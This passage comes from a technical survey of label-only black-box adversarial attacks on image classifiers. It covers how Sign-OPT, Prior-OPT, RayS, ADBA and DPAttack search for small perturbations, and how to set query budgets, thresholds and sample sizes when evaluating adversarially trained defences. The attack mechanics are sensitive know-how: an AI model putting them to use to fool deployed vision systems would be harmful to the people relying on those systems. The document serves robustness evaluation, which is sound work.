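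With q = 200, the typical cosine between the estimated and true gradients (the square root of E[γ²]) is about 0.20 for CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, and 0.03 for ImageNet, where d is 150,528. The corresponding angles are about 78 and 88 degrees, so the ImageNet estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient. The attack still makes progress because each update is slightly better than a random one and the gains add up. Reaching a typical cosine of 0.5 on ImageNet would take about 59,000 queries per update.

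Most of this error arises because 200 directions cover only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions. The crudeness of the labels adds little. If the attacker could measure the exact slope in all 200 directions, E[γ²] would be q/d, and the typical cosine for CIFAR-10 would rise only from 0.20 to about 0.26.

One remedy is to search in fewer dimensions. Xu and colleagues tested versions of their attacks that draw random directions from a space of 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions instead of the 268,203 of a full Inception-v4 input. Within the smaller space, the typical cosine is 0.12 instead of 0.02. This helps if the gradient's projection onto the smaller space keeps more than about a fifth of the gradient's length. On the undefended Inception-v4, searching the smaller space cut the mean distortion of their ARS-OPT attack after 10,000 queries from 9.3 to 3.9.

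ARS-OPT uses the same sign test but adds momentum, a running record of earlier updates. At each step, it mixes the current direction with the momentum, estimates the gradient at the resulting "lookahead" direction, and uses that estimate to update both the current direction and the momentum. For the momentum update, it divides the estimate by E[γ²] to correct its average size, which multiplies it by about 24 on CIFAR-10.

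In theory, an idealised version of ARS-OPT converges faster than Sign-OPT. Its error after T updates shrinks like 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), which deep networks are unlikely to satisfy. In practice, the gain varied. After 10,000 queries, the mean distortion on the Swin Transformer fell from 9.9 with Sign-OPT to 7.2 with ARS-OPT, but on Inception-v4 it rose from 8.8 to 9.3. With the same budget, ARS-OPT outperformed Sign-OPT more consistently in targeted attacks.

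### Borrowing gradients from another model

An attack can save queries by searching more cleverly or by starting with a better guess about the target's gradient. The gradient of a surrogate, a substitute model of the kind used in transfer attacks, serves as this guess, called a prior. Obtaining it takes no queries to the target.

Prior-OPT combines such priors with Sign-OPT. With one surrogate and q = 200, each update works as follows:

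1. The attacker finds the surrogate's own boundary along the current ray and computes the gradient there.
2. The attack tests 199 random directions on the target, all at right angles to the prior, and combines them into one direction as Sign-OPT does.
3. Binary searches on the target measure how quickly the distance to the boundary changes along the prior and along the combined direction. The attack weights the two accordingly.

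The last step protects against a bad prior by giving it almost no weight, but it takes extra queries. If each binary search needs 15 queries, an update with one surrogate takes 229 instead of 200, not counting the search for a step length.

Let α be the cosine between the prior and the target's true gradient. With one surrogate, the accuracy becomes:

E[γ²] = α² + (1 − α²) · (1/(d − 1)) · (2(q − 2)/π + 1)

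If α is 0.2, the typical cosine rises from 0.20 to 0.28 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.03 to 0.20 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, a mediocre surrogate therefore raises the cosine far more than 200 queries do.

The surrogate still has to resemble the target. Ma and colleagues attacked an undefended vision transformer (ViT) with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate, then added ConViT, whose design is closer to the target's. The table gives mean ℓ2 distortions.

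| Queries | Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 and ConViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.1 | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| 2,000 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 |
| 5,000 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

ResNet-50 alone improved the attack at first, but the attack was slightly worse once it had used 5,000 queries. With ConViT added, the attack was better at every query budget.

Surrogates cannot replace random directions. When Ma and colleagues removed the random directions from a targeted attack with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the mean distortion stayed at 53.4 from 2,000 queries to 20,000, while ordinary Sign-OPT reduced it to 13.2. An attacker can also use a surrogate to choose the starting direction, by running PGD on it. On Inception-v4, this reduced Prior-OPT's distortion at 1,000 queries from 49.3 to 22.9, but by 10,000 queries the distortion was slightly higher than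 without the PGD start.

Both Ma and colleagues and Xu and colleagues use adversarially trained surrogates for defended targets, probably because adversarial training changes which pixels matter most to a network, so an undefended surrogate would have a small α. The transfer attack LGV fails almost completely against an adversarially trained model, which supports this explanation.

An adversarially trained surrogate gives the attacker a considerable advantage. The attacker must know or guess how the defender trained the target and have a similar model. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues attacked defended ResNet-50 networks with surrogates that were also adversarially trained ResNet-50s, which is close to the best case for the attacker. An evaluator should report such attacks separately from those that use only queries, and should state each surrogate's architecture and the norm and ε used to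 train it. A surrogate with a different architecture from the target gives a more realistic test.

### Flipping signs in blocks

RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) is designed for the ℓ∞ norm and does not estimate gradients. It considers only changes that raise or lower each pixel value by the same amount r, before clipping to the valid brightness range. The attack searches for a pattern of increases and decreases that fools the model with a small r.

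This restriction suits the ℓ∞ norm because once one pixel value has changed by r, changing the others by up to r does not increase the distortion. For a linear classifier, the best attack always has this form. In the two-pixel example, raising both pixels increases the score, so it never changes the label. Flipping the first sign lowers the first pixel instead, and the image then reaches the boundary at r = 0.27, the smallest possible value.

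A CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 possible sign patterns, far too many to try individually. RayS therefore starts with all pluses and tries flipping the signs in blocks. It flips each half of the list of pixel values, then each quarter, then each eighth, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. It doesn't need a smooth boundary, but it is efficient only if neighbouring pixel values tend to need the same sign.

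RayS uses binary search to measure the distance to the boundary in a new direction. ADBA saves queries by comparing two flips at a time. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately and queries both images at the current r. If neither image fools the model, ADBA keeps the old pattern. If only one does, ADBA adopts that image's pattern. If both do, it lowers r in steps until one of them fails, then keeps the other pattern.

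ADBA therefore uses most of its queries to test blocks, at one query per block plus the comparisons. Doubling from 2 blocks up to 256 takes at least 510 queries, and the next level, with 512 blocks, takes at least 512 more, so a budget of 1,000 runs out before that level is finished. At that level, each block covers 6 pixel values on CIFAR-10 but 294 on ImageNet, so the attack cannot adjust fine details in a large photograph within this budget.

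DPAttack, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2026, changes both the starting pattern and the blocks. It divides the image into small squares and measures how strongly each spatial frequency, from smooth shading to fine texture, varies between them. It then generates random noise with the same mix of frequencies and keeps only the signs of the noise values. These steps require no queries. DPAttack also tries a pattern of coloured squares and starts from whichever pattern reaches the boundary sooner.

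The frequency-based pattern is a much better starting direction than ADBA's, which is all pluses. On an undefended ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.078 in the direction of the pattern, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's start. At ε = 0.05, many images therefore need few or no further queries.

The explanation for this advantage is less well supported. Liu and colleagues argue that models are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images, and describe the correlation as strong. In the brightness channel, it was 0.81 for ViT and 0.70 for an adversarially trained network, but only 0.03 for ResNet-50. In the two colour channels, ResNet-50's correlation was above 0.9.

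After the start, DPAttack flips signs in blocks that follow the pattern, treating each run of equal signs as one unit. This reduces an ImageNet picture from about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the size of the squares. The attack can set that size automatically, which takes about 15 queries on ordinary models and 25 on robust ones. Liu and colleagues also report a version with a fixed size, which they picked because it had the highest average success rate. The self-adjusting version is fairer for a comparison because it doesn't rely on a size chosen after seeing the results.

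### Why the norm can change the ranking

An attack that does well in one norm may do badly in another. Chen and colleagues compared three attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, running each for 20,000 queries. The table gives the median distortions of the untargeted attacks.

| Attack | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.27 | 0.019 |
| OPT | 0.29 | 0.073 |

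OPT needed about twice the distortion of HopSkipJump in the ℓ2 norm, but about 15 times as much in the ℓ∞ norm. On ImageNet, these ratios were 6 and 35. Testing a defence with OPT alone would have greatly overstated its robustness in ℓ∞.

Attacks designed for ℓ2 make large changes to the pixels that matter most and small changes elsewhere, which leaves most of the ℓ∞ allowance unused. If the boundary is flat and the gradient's values follow a bell curve, the smallest ℓ2 change that moves a CIFAR-10 image across the boundary has an ℓ∞ norm about three times the minimum needed, while the smallest ℓ∞ change has an ℓ2 norm only about 25% above the minimum. Running an ℓ2 attack and measuring its results in ℓ∞ is therefore unreliable.

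An attack can perform badly with unsuitable settings, even in the version for the right norm. In Chen and colleagues' test on an undefended ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ distortion after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so it must have succeeded on at least half of the images at ε = 0.05. Liu and colleagues report a success rate of only 21% for the same attack, budget and ε, also on an undefended ResNet-50. Different test images are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A difference in settings or code seems more likely, so evaluators should reproduce a published result for each attack on an undefended model before trusting the attack's results on a defended one.

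### A minimum set of attacks

For the ℓ2 norm, three attacks are a reasonable minimum:

- **HopSkipJump** follows the boundary, and so many papers include it that it makes new results comparable with old ones.
- **ARS-OPT in the reduced space** searches over directions. Among the attacks without surrogates that Xu and colleagues tested, it had the lowest distortion after 10,000 queries on the Swin Transformer, and only one rival beat it on Inception-v4.
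- **Prior-OPT with an adversarially trained surrogate** represents a better-equipped attacker. PARS-OPT, which adds surrogates to ARS-OPT, would also serve.

CGBA-H, a version of CGBA that also searches a reduced space, is worth adding to the ℓ2 set when the budget is 2,000 queries or fewer. At that budget, its mean distortion on Inception-v4 was 15.1, compared with 25.0 for ARS-OPT in the reduced space. ARS-OPT's designers produced these rankings using undefended models, so the rankings are useful for choosing which attacks to include but not for predicting which will perform best.

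For the ℓ∞ norm, the minimum should be:

- **HopSkipJump in its ℓ∞ version** estimates a gradient, so it can reveal weaknesses that a search over blocks misses. It also allows targeted attacks.
- **RayS** is the standard search over sign patterns. ADBA adds little beside it, since its lead in success rate disappeared on adversarially trained models.
- **DPAttack in its self-adjusting version** tests whether a good starting pattern is enough to break the model within a few dozen queries.

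Prior-OPT also has an ℓ∞ version, and testing it would show how much a surrogate helps in that norm. But it uses the ray search that did so badly for OPT, so it should supplement the other three attacks rather than replace any of them.

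## Setting the query budget, the distance threshold and the sample size

After choosing the models and attacks, an evaluator has to decide how many queries to allow, how small a change must be to count as a success, and how many images to attack. Each decision can change which attack performs best, as can the measure used to summarise the results.

### What the measures count

An attack run gives the evaluator, for each image at each query count, the size of the smallest change found so far that fools the model. The common measures all summarise these sizes.

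| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Mean distortion | average of the smallest changes found within the query budget |
| Median distortion | middle value of the same list |
| Attack success rate | share of attacked images with a change of at most ε within the budget |
| Queries per success | mean or median number of queries needed to get within ε, over successful images only |
| Area under the distortion curve | area beneath a plot of mean distortion against queries |
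| Average decision boundary distance | mean ℓ∞ distance to the boundary found by RayS |

The last measure, which Chen and Gu proposed alongside their RayS attack, is a mean distortion that describes a model instead of an attack. Like any distortion found by an attack, it is only an upper limit on the true distance to the decision boundary.

These measures can rank the same two attacks differently. The invented results below give the ℓ2 distortion each attack reached on five images with the same query budget.

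| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Image 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Image 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Image 5 | 16 | 5 |
| **Mean distortion** | 7 | 4 |
| **Median distortion** | 2 | 4 |
| **Success rate at ε = 3** | 60% | 20% |
| **Success rate at ε = 6** | 60% | 100% |

Attack A has the better median and the higher success rate at ε = 3, while Attack B has the better mean and the higher success rate at ε = 6. A finds smaller changes on most images but gets stuck on two, and those two dominate its mean. For a defence trained with a particular ε, the success rate at that ε is the most direct test.

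Another weakness of the mean is that it becomes infinite if the attack fails to find a misclassified version of even one image, because the distortion for that image is infinite. A paper should therefore say whether it drops such images or gives them a stand-in value. The median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

The area under the distortion curve depends mostly on how quickly an attack reduces distortion early on. The areas that Ma and colleagues report match the trapezoidal rule applied to the mean distortions at every thousand queries from 1,000 to 10,000. For Prior-OPT with one surrogate against Inception-v4, the area is 85,291, and 40% of it comes from between 1,000 and 2,000 queries. Starting the same attack from the result of a PGD attack on the surrogate reduced the area to 70,165, even though the final distortion was slightly higher.

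Ranking two attacks by area can also reverse the order given by their final distortion and success rate. Against the undefended Swin Transformer, HopSkipJump finished with a lower mean distortion than SurFree (10.6 against 13.1) and a higher success rate (70.3% against 58.3%). SurFree still had the smaller area, because its distortion fell faster early on.

### Why queries per success can mislead

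Averaging queries over successes alone can penalise an attack for solving hard images. Suppose one attack solves two easy images with 40 queries each and fails on the rest. A second attack solves the same two with 30 queries each, then solves two harder images with 500 and 700. The first attack averages 40 queries per success and the second 315, although the second used fewer queries on both easy images and solved twice as many images.

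Liu and colleagues point out this effect in their own results. On an undefended ResNet-50 with a budget of 1,000 queries, a label-only attack called Bounce averaged 110 queries per success and the self-adjusting DPAttack averaged 131. But Bounce succeeded on 18.5% of images and DPAttack on 97.5%. A version of Bounce with a different start had a median of 8 queries per success, at a success rate of 22%. Its median over all images was above 1,000 because it failed on more than half of them.

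A simple correction is to count each failure as the full budget. Bounce then averages about 835 queries per image and DPAttack about 153. These averages are too low, because the failed images would have needed more than 1,000 queries, but they no longer favour an attack that fails on hard images. Another option is to compare query counts only on images that both attacks solved.

The average number of queries per success also depends on the budget. DPAttack averaged 31 queries with a budget of 100 and 180 with a budget of 5,000, because the larger budget let it succeed on more of the difficult images. Averages from papers with different budgets are therefore not comparable.

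In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compare 59 attacks that work without access to a model's internals. They consider success rate together with the mean and median query counts, and look for attacks that do better on all three. This rule is safe, but it leaves many pairs of attacks unranked.

### Choosing the query budget

One query budget is not enough to compare two attacks, because their distortion curves often cross. Xu and colleagues measured these mean ℓ2 distortions on the undefended Inception-v4. Prior-OPT used two surrogates, and the other attacks used none.

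| Queries | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Sign-OPT, untargeted | Prior-OPT, targeted | ARS-OPT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 44.53 | 48.23 | 42.63 | 65.53 |
| 4,000 | 26.31 | 23.27 | 30.32 | 46.60 |
| 10,000 | 11.65 | 8.79 | 21.44 | 24.02 |
| 20,000 | not reported | not reported | 17.98 | 12.69 |

Sign-OPT overtakes HopSkipJump between 2,000 and 4,000 queries. In the targeted attacks, ARS-OPT overtakes Prior-OPT only after 10,000 queries, so an evaluator who stopped at 10,000 would have picked the weaker attack for an attacker with a larger query budget.

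The query budget should depend on what the study is meant to find out. About 1,000 queries suits a study of what an attacker could do against a service that charges for each request. A study of the model's robustness needs at least 10,000 queries, or 20,000 for targeted attacks, because distortions are often still falling at smaller budgets. Reporting results at several budgets takes almost no extra computation, since a run of 10,000 queries includes all the smaller budgets.

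Every query to the target should count towards the budget, including those used to find a starting point or tune the attack. This matters most when the budget is tiny. With a budget of 10, the self-adjusting DPAttack succeeded on no images because it was still adjusting the size of its squares. The fixed-size version succeeded on 37%, but its budget excluded the queries used to choose that size.

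Computation on the attacker's own machine doesn't use queries, but it takes time. Suya and colleagues argue that evaluations should account for this time, mainly because fast transfer attacks can fit in more steps and succeed more often. Ma and colleagues treat run time as secondary to queries and success rate. For a label-only attack on a paid service, queries are probably the tighter limit.

Run time still affects how many queries and images an evaluator can use. On one V100 graphics processor, 10,000 queries against ResNet-101 took 112 seconds per image with Sign-OPT and 342 seconds with Prior-OPT. At those rates, 1,000 images would take about 31 hours with Sign-OPT and 95 hours with Prior-OPT.

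### Matching the distance threshold to the training radius

A large distance threshold can make a defence look broken when the attack has only used larger perturbations than the defence was trained to resist. Ma et al. and Xu et al. count an ℓ2 attack on ImageNet as successful if the distortion is below √(0.001d), where d is the number of values in the image. For a 224 × 224 colour image, d is 150,528 and the threshold is 12.27.

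To compare this with an ℓ∞ training radius, consider the longest ℓ2 change that stays within the radius. It is the one that moves every value by the full ε, so its length is:

√(d · ε²) = ε√d

With the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255, the largest change used to train the defence has a length of 0.0157 × 388, or about 6.09. The success threshold is twice that length.

| Images | d | Threshold √(0.001d) | Training ε (ℓ∞) | Longest ℓ2 change within ε |
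|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.75 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.27 | 4/255 | 6.09 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 16.38 | 4/255 | 8.12 |

The threshold matches the training radius on CIFAR-10 because a change of length √(0.001d), spread evenly over the image, moves each value by √0.001, or about 0.0316 (8.06 brightness levels). It therefore suits a radius of 8/255 at any resolution, but ImageNet models are usually trained at 4/255.

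On a 224 by 224 image, any change with an ℓ2 length between 6.09 and 12.27 counts as a success, even though it must exceed the 4/255 limit somewhere. A change right at the threshold must move at least one value by 8 levels. Such a result may be useful because it shows that the model has adversarial examples at that ℓ2 distance, but it does not show that adversarial training failed within the 4/255 limit used in training.

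Shorter changes can also break the limit if they fall on only a few pixels, as in the earlier example of two black pixels turned white. So although 1.75 and 1.74 are nearly equal, an ℓ2 test at that threshold and an ℓ∞ test at 8/255 allow very different changes.

The threshold also needs care for models trained in the ℓ2 norm. Their usual radii are about 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet, so a threshold of 12.27 is about four times the ImageNet radius. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues use a threshold of 1.0, which is stricter than the 1.75 their ImageNet formula would give but still twice the usual radius.

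The main success rate should therefore use the same norm and ε as the defence's training. Results for ℓ2 attacks on an ℓ∞-trained model belong in a separate column. The evaluator can also record the largest change to any pixel value in each successful image. If that change is within ε, the image is a valid adversarial example under the ℓ∞ limit, whichever attack found it. A low count of such images is weak evidence of robustness, because ℓ2 attacks aren't designed to stay within that limit.

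### How many images to attack

Many published comparisons use too few images to separate attacks with similar success rates. Liu and colleagues attacked 200 images per model, so a single image is worth half a percentage point. Suppose an attack succeeds on 45 of the 200, or 22.5%. The standard error is:

√(0.225 × 0.775 / 200) ≈ 0.030

That is about 3 percentage points. Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest formula for small samples, gives a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 29%. With 1,000 images and the same success rate, the interval narrows to between 20% and 25%.

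Comparing two attacks on the same images is more sensitive, because image difficulty then affects both equally. Only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds help distinguish them. If the attacks were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that succeeds on any such image.

Suppose one attack succeeds on 45 of 200 images and another succeeds on 41 of the same images. If the 45 include all 41, the attacks disagree on four images, and the first succeeds on all four. A split that one-sided happens by chance 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5% of the time. If instead the first attack alone succeeds on 20 images and the second alone on 16, a gap at least that large happens by chance about 60% of the time. Neither result is good evidence that the first attack is better.

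A lead of six images is the smallest that can be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only if the two methods' results differ on no other images, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. The minimum lead is therefore 3 percentage points on 200 images and 0.6 points on 1,000.

Random choices inside an attack add further noise. On the undefended ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's success rate was 20.0% with a budget of 300 queries, 16.5% with 400 and 20.5% with 500. A longer run includes everything a shorter one found, so the rate could not have fallen if all three figures came from one run. They probably come from separate runs, and the dip of seven images suggests how much such runs can differ. Repeating each attack with a few random seeds would measure this variation directly.

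For ImageNet, 1,000 images is a reasonable standard. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 images, each with one image per class, and concluded that one such set is varied enough to give reliable results. A set of 200 images leaves out at least four-fifths of the classes. On CIFAR-10, where attacks run faster, Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 test images.

Mean and median distortions also need confidence intervals. The evaluator can get these by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples of the same size from the attacked images, with repeats allowed, and recording how much the mean or median varies between samples.

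### Which images to include

The attack success rate should cover only images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Otherwise, images the model already misclassifies count as successes that require no queries. The public TRADES checkpoint for CIFAR-10 misclassifies about 15% of unchanged test images, so an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of about 15%.

Dong and colleagues use this restriction for untargeted attacks, but they calculate accuracy under attack over the whole test set. If a paper reports the model's ordinary accuracy and the attack's success rate, readers can calculate accuracy under attack themselves. For example, if a model classifies 85% of unchanged images correctly and an attack succeeds on 20% of those, accuracy under attack is 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%.

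Comparing two models is harder because they classify different images correctly. Attacking each model on the images it classifies correctly describes each one fairly, but the more accurate model may be tested on harder images. Using only the images that both models classify correctly removes this difference, but it also removes some of the most difficult images. It is best to draw one random sample, attack each model on the images it classifies correctly, and then repeat the calculation for the shared images.

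Stricter selection can change the results more. For a test on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, Ma and colleagues chose 1,000 images that CLIP and five surrogates all classified correctly. Images that all six models classify correctly are probably clearer than average and further from the decision boundary. Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the boundary take more queries to attack, and that some resist every method. Publishing the list of selected images lets others repeat the test on the same images.

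The choice of target class also matters in targeted attacks. Dong et al. pick a wrong class at random, whereas Ma et al. and Xu et al. use the next class in the data set's list. ImageNet lists many similar classes side by side, such as breeds of dog, so the next class is probably an easier target on average.

### Giving every attack a fair start

With small budgets, the starting point can matter more than the search. Liu and colleagues tested several starting points with ADBA's search on an undefended vision transformer, allowing 500 queries. The success rate was 52.5% from Gaussian noise and 76.5% from a randomly chosen image of another class.

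Starting an attack from a point found with a surrogate model can help even more. Ma and colleagues gave rival attacks the same PGD starting points they used to improve their own. One of these attacks, Biased Boundary Attack, is a version of the Boundary Attack that also uses a surrogate's gradients. The table gives success rates after 1,000 queries on an undefended ResNet-101, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

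| Attack | Usual start | PGD start |
|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary Attack | 47.6% | 89.8% |
| Prior-OPT | 42.0% | 94.6% |

Prior-OPT was about 6 points behind with the usual starts but about 5 points ahead with the PGD start. The PGD start also roughly doubled the number of images on which each attack succeeded. Most of the success at this budget therefore came from the transfer attack that supplied the start rather than from the label-only search.

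A comparison of search methods should start every attack from the same image where the attack's design allows it. For targeted attacks, Ma and colleagues and Xu and colleagues do this by using the same picture of the target class for all methods. Some attacks, such as DPAttack, have a special start built in. For these, the evaluator should also report the distortion and success rate at the start, so that readers can see how much the search improved on them.

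### Reporting whole curves

Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of defences against the same attack could change with ε or with the number of attack steps. They therefore recommend reporting two curves instead of a single success rate, with accuracy or success rate plotted against ε in one and against attack strength in the other. For a label-only attack, attack strength is the number of queries.

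The curve of success rate against ε is easy to draw for attacks that try to minimize the distortion, because it can be computed from their final distortions. An attack designed for a fixed ε takes more work, because the evaluator has to run a binary search on each image for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds.

The second curve distinguishes between models with the same final robust accuracy. If one model's accuracy falls to zero after 100 queries and another's after 10,000, both end at zero, but the second model takes 100 times as many queries to defeat.

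The most useful record is a file with the smallest distortion found for each image at a series of query counts, such as 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. Readers can calculate nearly every measure from it, including success rates at thresholds the original paper didn't use. It also shows how much results vary from image to image, which Suya and colleagues say most evaluations hide by reporting overall success rates and query counts.

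In the invented example, the success rate of attack A rises to 60% by ε = 2 and then stays flat until ε = 14. Attack B reaches only 20% at ε = 2, but matches A at ε = 4 and reaches 100% at ε = 5. A plot of both curves would show that A is better for small changes and B for larger ones, whereas a table with one value of ε would show only one of these results.

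## Attack success against adversarially trained models at fixed budgets

Liu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 200 images per network. With 1,000 queries per image, the best label-only attacks succeeded about half as often on an adversarially trained ImageNet network as on an undefended one, and less than a quarter as often on CIFAR-10.

The table gives their success rates at 1,000 queries. The undefended networks are a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and both defended networks are Wide ResNets.

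| Attack | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack, fixed size | 95.5% | 50.5% | 98.0% | 22.5% |
| DPAttack, self-adjusting | 97.5% | 48.5% | 97.0% | 21.0% |
| ADBA | 93.5% | 45.0% | 97.0% | 20.0% |
| RayS | 89.5% | 44.5% | 93.5% | 20.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 20.5% | 10.5% | 49.5% | 4.5% |
| Bounce, random start | 18.5% | 10.5% | 53.0% | 3.5% |
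| TtBA | 32.5% | 3.5% | 77.5% | 1.5% |

TtBA, HopSkipJump and Bounce all estimate the normal to the decision boundary. Of the three, TtBA performs best on both undefended networks and worst on both defended ones, so their ranking on the undefended networks poorly predicts their ranking on the defended ones.

HopSkipJump's low rates are weak evidence about adversarial training, because the attack also did badly on the undefended ResNet-50, probably due to unsuitable settings. In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues measured an even lower rate, 12.7%, on an undefended ResNet-50 with the same ε and ten times as many queries.

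The main results in the ADBA paper cover six undefended ImageNet networks, and adversarially trained ones appear only in an appendix. With a budget of 10,000 queries on ResNet-50, ADBA succeeded on 99.1% of images and RayS on 98.8%, but ADBA needed a median of 332 queries per success, compared with 721 for RayS. The ratio was similar on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues attacked, where the median was 101 queries for ADBA and 222 for RayS.

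DPAttack's lead depends on combining its starting pattern with its own search. Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on the defended ImageNet network with 500 queries. ADBA's search succeeded on 45.0% of images from its usual start, which brightens every pixel, but on only 28.5% from DPAttack's frequency-based pattern. DPAttack's search succeeded on 47.0% from the frequency-based pattern, and the complete attack, which also uses coloured squares, reached 50.5%. On an undefended vision transformer, ADBA's search did equally well from both starts.

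### What differed besides the training

The defended ImageNet network is a Wide ResNet-50, which has about 69 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues identify the CIFAR-10 target only as an adversarially trained Wide ResNet from RobustBench, and such networks vary widely in robustness there.

Architecture alone can greatly change attack success. With 500 queries and ε = 0.05, ADBA succeeded on 87.5% of images for the undefended ResNet-50, but on only 52.0% for SwinV2-T and 49.5% for DeiT-B, two undefended transformers. It succeeded on 45.0% for the adversarially trained Wide ResNet, so comparing that network with DeiT-B would make adversarial training appear to have almost no effect.

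With more queries, success rates on the defended and undefended models would probably differ more. On ViT-B-32, another undefended transformer, ADBA's success rate rose from 75.5% at 500 queries to 100% at 10,000. On the defended network, the rate was 45.0% at both 500 and 1,000 queries.

The ImageNet test also allowed larger changes than the defence was trained to resist. The network's training radius was 8/255, or about 0.031, so the test limit of 0.05 is about 1.6 times as large. Liu and colleagues probably used 0.05 for the CIFAR-10 networks too, as they did in their other CIFAR-10 tests. They also attacked the defended ImageNet network at other limits:

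| ε | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed size | DPAttack, self-adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 26.0% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| 0.05 | 45.0% | 50.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.08 | 73.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| 0.10 | 85.5% | 87.0% | 86.5% |

At 0.03, just inside the training radius, the attacks succeeded on slightly more than a quarter of images. A reader who saw only the result at 0.05 would therefore underestimate how well the defence works within that radius.

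DPAttack's advantage also looks smaller across the whole table. The fixed-size version fooled 11 more of the 200 images than ADBA did at ε = 0.05, but only one to four more at the other limits. Given the sampling error with 200 images, DPAttack is at best slightly stronger than ADBA against this network.

### Why a failed attack gives only an upper limit

Because a failed attack doesn't prove that an image has no adversarial example within ε, attack results limit robust accuracy from one side only:

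robust accuracy ≤ accuracy on unchanged images × (1 − attack success rate)

Here, robust accuracy means accuracy against every possible change within ε, which Djilani and colleagues describe as generally intractable to compute exactly.

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists, because it ran out of queries, or because its search doesn't cover the changes that would work. Extra queries may not help in the last case. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a network mislabels a two-pixel image only when the first pixel rises by at least 0.09 and the second changes by at most 0.05. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 and leaving the second alone fools the network. But RayS changes both pixels by the same amount, so it would not find this change even with unlimited queries.

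Combining attacks can lower the upper limit on robust accuracy. On the defended ImageNet network, RayS succeeded on 89 of the 200 images and ADBA on 90. If ADBA's successes include all of RayS's, the two attacks together break 90 images, and at most 55% of the sample can be robust. If the two attacks succeed on entirely different images, they break 179, and at most 10.5% can be robust. The successes probably overlap heavily because the attacks search in similar ways, but confirming this would require the results for each image.

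### Label-only and white-box attacks on the same networks

The study by Djilani and colleagues allows a direct comparison with white-box results for only one decision-based attack, SignFlip. SignFlip shrinks a change that already fools the model and randomly flips the signs of some pixel changes. Of the study's 12 other main attacks, nine create changes on a substitute model and apply them to the target without querying it. BASES and TREMBA combine substitute models with queries, and Square Attack uses the target's scores.

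The study first compared an undefended ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 5,000 ImageNet images at ε = 4/255. Both networks had the same architecture, so this comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training better than the one by Liu and colleagues. Eleven of the 13 attacks succeeded on more than 40% of images against the undefended network (SignFlip was one of the two exceptions), but none reached 17% against the defended one. Even with four times as many queries, BASES and TREMBA were far less successful against the defended network than against the undefended one.

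The researchers then attacked other defended networks from RobustBench. The table compares their results with those of AutoAttack, which is mostly white-box, on the same networks and at the same ε = 4/255.

| Network | AutoAttack | Square Attack (scores) | SignFlip (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% |
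| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

The first three networks had standard adversarial training. The other three also had extensive pre-training and data augmentation, which lowered the success rates of all three attacks.

AutoAttack succeeded on 10 to 21 times as many images as SignFlip. For the ResNet-50, SignFlip missed adversarial examples for at least 39% of the attacked images. Judged by SignFlip alone, the network would have seemed robust on about 96% of the images it classifies correctly, but the true share is at most about 56%.

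Part of this gap arises because SignFlip, which dates from 2020, was weak even on the undefended network. The study included neither RayS nor the newer sign-flipping attacks. Its conclusion that advanced black-box attacks struggle against adversarial training is well supported for transfer attacks, but much less so for label-only attacks.

Liu and colleagues give no white-box results for their two defended networks, but the CIFAR-10 result suggests that DPAttack also misses many adversarial examples that a white-box attack could find, unless the target was one of the strongest models on RobustBench. DPAttack's best success rate on CIFAR-10 was 22.5%, probably at ε = 0.05. At the smaller limit of 8/255, AutoAttack succeeds on 21.3% of correctly classified images even for the very robust network from Bartoldson and colleagues, and on 37% to 50% for the older adversarially trained networks.

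### Targeted attacks

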